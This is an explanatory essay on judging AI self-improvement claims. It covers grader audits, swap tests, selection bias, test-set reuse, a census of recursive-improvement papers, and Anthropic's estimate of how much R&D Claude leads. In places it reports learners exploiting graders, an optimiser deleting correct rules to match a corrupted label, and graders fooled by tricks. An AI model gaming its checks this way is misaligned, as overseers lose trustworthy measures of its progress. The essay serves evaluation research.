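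Some attempts will remain unclear, and discarding them can bias the result because they may fail more often than others. It is safer to calculate the error rate twice, counting the unclear attempts first as successes and then as failures. If an audit of 400 accepted attempts finds 60 clear failures and 20 unclear cases, the error rate is between 15% and 20%, before allowing for sampling error. A wide range is a reason to collect better evidence, such as another camera view.

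Reference labels can also be corrupted after people have assigned them. In one of Wahi's systems for checking contracts, a corrupted label led the optimiser to delete correct compliance rules so that the system would agree with the label. Some reference labels may also come from a model rather than from people. For the software ratings, engineers scored 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model tuned to match them scored the other 39. Wahi acknowledges that this gives a model the role the paper argues against. Anyone using an audit should know which labels came from people and be able to trace each label to its source.

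### Responding to a bad audit

An operator whose audit exceeds the limit has four main options, which can be combined.

| Response | What favours it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten the acceptance rule | The grader's scores separate most false positives from real successes, and new attempts are cheap | Lost successes |
| Relabel stored attempts | A better check exists, and the harness kept the evidence | Grading and retraining |
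| Pause training | The cause is unknown, or errors are rising fast | Delay |
| Roll back to an earlier version | The learner has already picked up the error | Progress made since that version |

Tightening the cut-off is the easiest change, and Guan and colleagues' results indicate when it works. In three settings, the judge's scores separated successes from the main type of failure with an AUROC of at least 0.95, and a stricter cut-off raised the robot's final success rate by about 11 points. The separation was weaker in the setting where a stricter cut-off did serious harm. The new cut-off there was 0.995, and only about a third of real successes in the test set reached it. An operator can measure this trade-off on the audited attempts before changing the cut-off. The operator should then measure the new cut-off's error rate on a fresh sample, since the audited attempts were used to choose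 it.

Relabelling is better when the errors share an identifiable cause. In the earlier example, the grader had accepted 6,800 successes and 1,200 failures. A second check that removed 80% of the failures and 5% of the successes would leave 6,460 successes and 240 failures, cutting the share of failures from 15% to under 4%. Cleaning the data does not change a learner that has already trained on it, so the operator has to retrain from the version of the learner that existed before the bad labels.

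Pausing training is the least disruptive response to an unclear audit result. It prevents further damage while people take a second sample and look for the cause, and training can resume if the first result was a false alarm. A pause makes less sense when the audit has already identified the problem and a repair is ready.

Rolling back is appropriate when true success has fallen or the learner has begun to exploit the grader, because even correct labels may take a long time to undo what it has learned. Wahi's system rolls back small changes automatically, restoring the last version that worked if three attempts to fix a rejected edit fail. For a longer run, the operator must first find when the problem began. If the harness has saved 16 versions and the latest is bad, auditing the middle one shows which half to search, and four audits are enough to find the first bad version, as long as every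 version after it is also bad. The operator must also repair the grader before restarting, or the learner is likely to relearn the same error.

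## Judging a claim of self-improvement

A chart of rising scores can be used to support several claims, from "the latest version is better than the first" to "the system has become better at improving itself". The stronger claims need evidence that the chart does not contain. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) matches each claim to the evidence it needs.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Weaker evidence that people often offer |
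|---|---|---|
| The final system is better than the first | Results for both on tasks the loop never used, from an independent grader | A gain in the score that guided the loop |
| Gains accumulate over rounds | An independent result for each saved version, on one fixed set of tasks | A single independent result at the end |
| The gains repeat | Two or more complete runs from the same start, each tested independently | Repeated tests of one finished system |
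| The improving procedure itself got better | A swap test | A better final system |

Many useful loops satisfy the first three rows without ever changing their procedure. A developer who claims only that the final system is better needs to satisfy only the first row.

### The swap test

When an agent revises its own improvement procedure, the agent and the procedure usually change together, so one run can't separate their effects. Suppose a coding agent gains 2 points in the first round and 6 in the tenth. The procedure may have improved, or the agent may have reached a state where any procedure would produce quick gains. Shrinking gains are just as ambiguous, because the procedure may have improved while the agent got close to its ceiling.

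A swap test removes the ambiguity. The tester makes two copies of one starting system, improves one with the earlier procedure and the other with the later one on the same budget, and grades the results independently. The copies must be identical because systems with equal scores can respond differently to the same procedure. In an example from Chen and colleagues, two systems both score zero, but any procedure raises the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.8. Comparing an early procedure on the first system with a late one on the second would falsely suggest that the procedure had improved greatly.

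MetaRSI reports such a test. The original procedure added 4.9 points to a released system, and the updated procedure added 7.2 to an identical copy. The answer can depend on the model. STOP applied a code-improving program to itself, and the improved version helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. A swap test can also be inconclusive. AIDE² compared an agent from its loop with a human-engineered agent from the researchers' company, using each as the improver in three runs. The two groups finished at 0.780 and 0.782.

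Researchers more commonly run the whole loop twice, once with the improvement procedure free to change and once with it frozen. This measures whether letting the procedure change is worthwhile over a run. But the two runs soon produce different systems, so the comparison doesn't show that the later procedure would beat the earlier one on the same system. Even less evidence exists for robots. Luo and colleagues found no study on physical robots that isolated the gains from a system improving its own improvement procedure.

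### How selection alone creates gains

The first row of the table requires independent test tasks and an independent grader. The tasks must not have been used to choose anything, including which version to report, and the grader must not share the loop's errors.

The best of several scores overstates the agent's true success rate, even when the grader is perfect. Suppose 20 versions of an agent all have a true success rate of 50%, and the harness tests each on 100 pass/fail tasks. Each score then has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top version scores about 59%, 9 points above what it would average on new tasks. The next table gives the expected excess for other cases.

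| Equally good versions compared | Excess with 100 tasks | Excess with 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 16.2 points | 5.1 points |

Real versions of one agent tend to succeed on the same tasks, which reduces the excess. A correlation of 0.75 between their scores halves it.

The same arithmetic can produce a convincing chart. Chen and colleagues analyse a loop that scores a starting system and then a series of proposals, none of them any better, and accepts each proposal that beats the current score. The second score has a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest so far, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. With 99 proposals, the loop accepts an average of

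1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 = 4.2

changes. On a 100-task test like the one above, the reported gain would average 12.5 points, with no real gain at all. The chart can't go down, because the loop never accepts a lower score.

A developer can measure this effect by running the loop with shuffled feedback, so that any gain must come from selection. Scoring the winner again also helps. Athanor's developers re-evaluated 23 of their best candidates, and in 19 cases the first score was higher than the average of the later ones.

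### Graders that share the loop's errors

New tasks don't solve the problem if the final grader makes the same mistakes as the grader inside the loop. Let b be the amount by which the loop's own judge overrates a system, and λ the share of that bias that the final grader has too. If the final grader has no other systematic error,

measured gain − true gain = λ × (b at the end − b at the start).

Suppose the loop's judge overrates the first system by 10 points and the last by 30. A final grader that shares half of this bias will overstate the gain by 10 points, however many new tasks it grades. A constant bias would not affect the comparison, but training against a judge tends to increase the bias.

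Using another developer's model does not guarantee a λ of zero, as the panels of judges in an earlier section showed. Measuring λ requires a reference with unrelated errors, such as an executable test or careful human grading. Chen and colleagues describe one system, MASS, in which a single model acted as agent, evaluator and optimiser, and one of the two outside judges had also generated the practice tasks. The judges' evaluations showed gains, but results on two benchmarks with executable tests were flat.

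### How repeated use wears out a test set

A test set becomes less reliable each time its results influence what the learner tries next. For example, a learner that knows none of the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions could submit 100 sets of random guesses and receive a score for each. It could then reverse the answers in every set that scored below 50% and answer each question with the majority answer from the resulting sets. This final submission would score about 79% on the test but 50% on new questions. The best of the random sets would score only about 62% on the test, so combining the feedback inflates the score more than picking the best set does.

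Using a new test set for every decision would help, but good tasks are expensive to create. Two methods from 2015 make one set last longer by limiting the information the learner receives from it. The reusable holdout uses differential privacy, which limits how much any answer reveals about a single item, usually by adding random noise. The Ladder, designed for competition leaderboards, releases a new score only when a submission is significantly better than the previous best. In the guessing example, the Ladder would withhold most of the 100 scores from the learner.

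*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter method called REUSE. In each round, an agent proposes up to K changes, and the harness compares each with the current system on a fixed test set. The agent learns only which change the harness promoted, if any. It can adapt to these decisions, but a short list of them reveals little about the test set.

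If the harness has made m promotions in the t − 1 earlier rounds, those decisions could have followed C(t − 1, m) × Kᵐ different histories, where C(t − 1, m) is the number of ways to choose which rounds had a promotion. Each history determines the agent's next proposals without any further help from the test set, so an ordinary statistical test is valid for each one. REUSE makes the tests strict enough to cover every history at once. Each comparison receives an error allowance of

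δ = α / [t(t + 1)(m + 1)(m + 2) × C(t − 1, m) × Kᵐ⁺¹],

and these allowances add up to at most α, the accepted chance of even one false promotion in the whole run.

The harness compares the two systems only on tasks where exactly one of them succeeds. If a change brings no improvement, the changed system wins each of these tasks with a probability of at most one half, so a large majority of wins is evidence of a real gain. The table assumes 2,000 tasks, with only one system succeeding on 200 of them, α = 5% and K = 8. Half of each allowance goes to the comparison and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain.

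| Rule | Wins needed out of 200 | Measured gain this represents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test at the 5% level | 113 | 1.3 points |
| REUSE, first round | 123 | 2.3 points |
| REUSE, round 50 after three promotions | 154 | 5.4 points |

By round 50, the test must cover 9.4 million possible histories, so REUSE will miss small improvements late in a run. A larger test set lets it detect smaller improvements. The agent can also use separate development data to pick one change before each comparison, which reduces K to 1.

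### What REUSE achieved

Sun and colleagues tested the method on an agent that improved a program for classifying forest land. A small language model proposed changes for 200 rounds, and they ran each acceptance rule 30 times for each test set size. They counted a promotion as false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 examples that none of the methods had used. Most of the percentages below are calculated from their published averages.

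| Rule for accepting changes | False promotions, 2,000 tasks | Final true gain | False promotions, 10,000 tasks | Final true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a population of high scorers ("Elite") | 20.7% | 6.7 points | 14% | 6.9 points |
| Accept the highest score in each round | 19% | 7.0 points | 17% | 7.2 points |
| Ordinary test at the 5% level | 2% | 6.5 points | 1% | 7.2 points |
| 5% error budget split evenly over all comparisons | 0% | 2.4 points | 0% | 6.9 points |
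| REUSE | 0% | 7.0 points | 0% | 7.2 points |

REUSE made about 96 promotions with the smaller test set, so even though it recorded no false promotions, the true false-promotion rate could be as high as about 3%. The result also comes from only one classification task.

The final gains are less favourable to REUSE than the false-promotion rates. Accepting the highest score produced an equally good final program, and the reused test set overstated that program's gain by only 0.4 points. False promotions evidently did little lasting damage here. The stricter rule is more useful when each change takes resources, or when someone needs to know which changes worked. REUSE also does not check the grader's verdicts, so if a trick reliably fools the grader on new tasks too, REUSE will promote it as a real improvement.

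Other evidence also suggests that reuse is often less harmful than it could be in theory. Sun and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both cite studies of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and Kaggle, a site for prediction competitions, where years of reuse had caused less overfitting than in the theoretical worst case. Worst-case theory covers learners like the one that combined random guesses, while most people submit systems they expect to work. Sun and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of AI research agents that supports the same conclusion.

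An automated loop that selects on a small set of tasks can still badly overstate its progress. The Mendel Gödel Machine raised a coding agent's accuracy from 50.8% to 93.2%, a gain of 42.4 points, on the 60 tasks that guided its search. The same agent also improved on two other benchmarks, but only by 10.0 and 13.3 points. Those benchmarks contain different kinds of task, so overfitting may explain only part of the difference.

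### How often studies report the evidence

Chen and colleagues counted how often researchers provide the evidence listed in the first table. They searched the preprint server arXiv for papers up to 17 October 2026 that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. Of 173 records, 114 reported an experiment with an improving system, and 90 of these described their own system as recursive. The table covers these 90 records.

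| Evidence reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| A test on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| A comparison with another use of the same budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| Independent tests of two or more complete runs | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| A swap test with matched budgets, among studies that claim a better procedure | 4 of 26 (15%) |

Nearly all the studies that claimed a better procedure made some comparison, but usually the wrong kind. Three ran a swap test without stating that the budgets matched, seven compared a changing procedure with a frozen one, nine made some other comparison, and three made none. Repeat runs were also scarce, with 73% of the studies reporting a single run or not stating the number. The resources needed to run a whole loop again probably explain much of this shortage.

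The budget comparison in the second row addresses a different objection, that a loop making 1,000 attempts may beat its starting system only because it searched more. To show that the loop itself contributed, a developer can give the starting system the same budget for ordinary search and compare the results.

The census has a similar weakness, because a language model did most of the coding. The model read each paper in full and proposed every code with a supporting passage. A person then coded 30 randomly chosen studies without seeing the model's answers. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing who had assigned which code, and chose the person's code 174 times and the model's 3 times.

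The model sometimes coded studies too favorably. Among the recursive studies in the human-checked sample, only 45% had tested on tasks not used for selection, compared with 60% in the full count, and 14% had tested repeat runs, compared with 22%. These sample percentages are rough because they cover only 22 studies, but they suggest that the 60% is too high. The swap-test figures are more reliable because a second coder independently checked each of those comparisons.

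The count covers only what papers report, so an experiment the researchers ran but left out counts as missing. It also excludes work that doesn't use the phrase, although a separate set of 20 well-known studies, nearly all from outside the search, showed a similar pattern. Missing evidence does not mean a system failed to improve, but in 24 of the 114 studies, the researchers reported that gains inside the loop carried over only partly, or not at all, to an outside test.

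### A company's estimate of its own automation

The same questions apply to claims about whole companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish how much of their research AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

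Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal July work records, messages and documents and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks. In the validation step that IT之家 describes, a separate Claude model then assigned each task a level of automation. This keeps the investigator from grading its own findings, but the two Claude models may share errors. If AI agents wrote some of the records, both models may also accept an agent's account of who did the work.

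The increase may still be real. If the judge's error rates were the same in February and August, wrongly crediting Claude could explain only about 1 of the 26 points, because the February total was under 1%. But the error rates may have changed as Claude took on more tasks close to the boundary between collaborating and leading. For example, if Claude led 10% of the work and collaborated on 80%, and the judge misclassified one in five collaborative tasks as led by Claude, the estimate would be 10% + 16% = 26%. Before relying on the figure, a reader should therefore check how often the judge agreed with the people who did the work, particularly near that boundary.

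Even if the 26% figure is correct, it would not establish any of the four claims in the first table, because it measures the share of work Claude leads, not how much better the results are. It doesn't determine the speed of research either. If all tasks took equally long, and Claude finished its 26% instantly while the rest took as long as before, the work would go 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. Help with the other tasks could increase this speedup, and time spent checking Claude's work could reduce it.

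Asking employees instead would not necessarily be better. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about overall risk. Its reasons included the survey's sample size and framing, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data and have them monitor measures like this one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of such access, though it addresses the speed of progress and not the 26% directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's main estimate as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), with research done by AI probably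 accounting for most of the acceleration.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Readers can check only part of the reasoning behind the acceleration estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.
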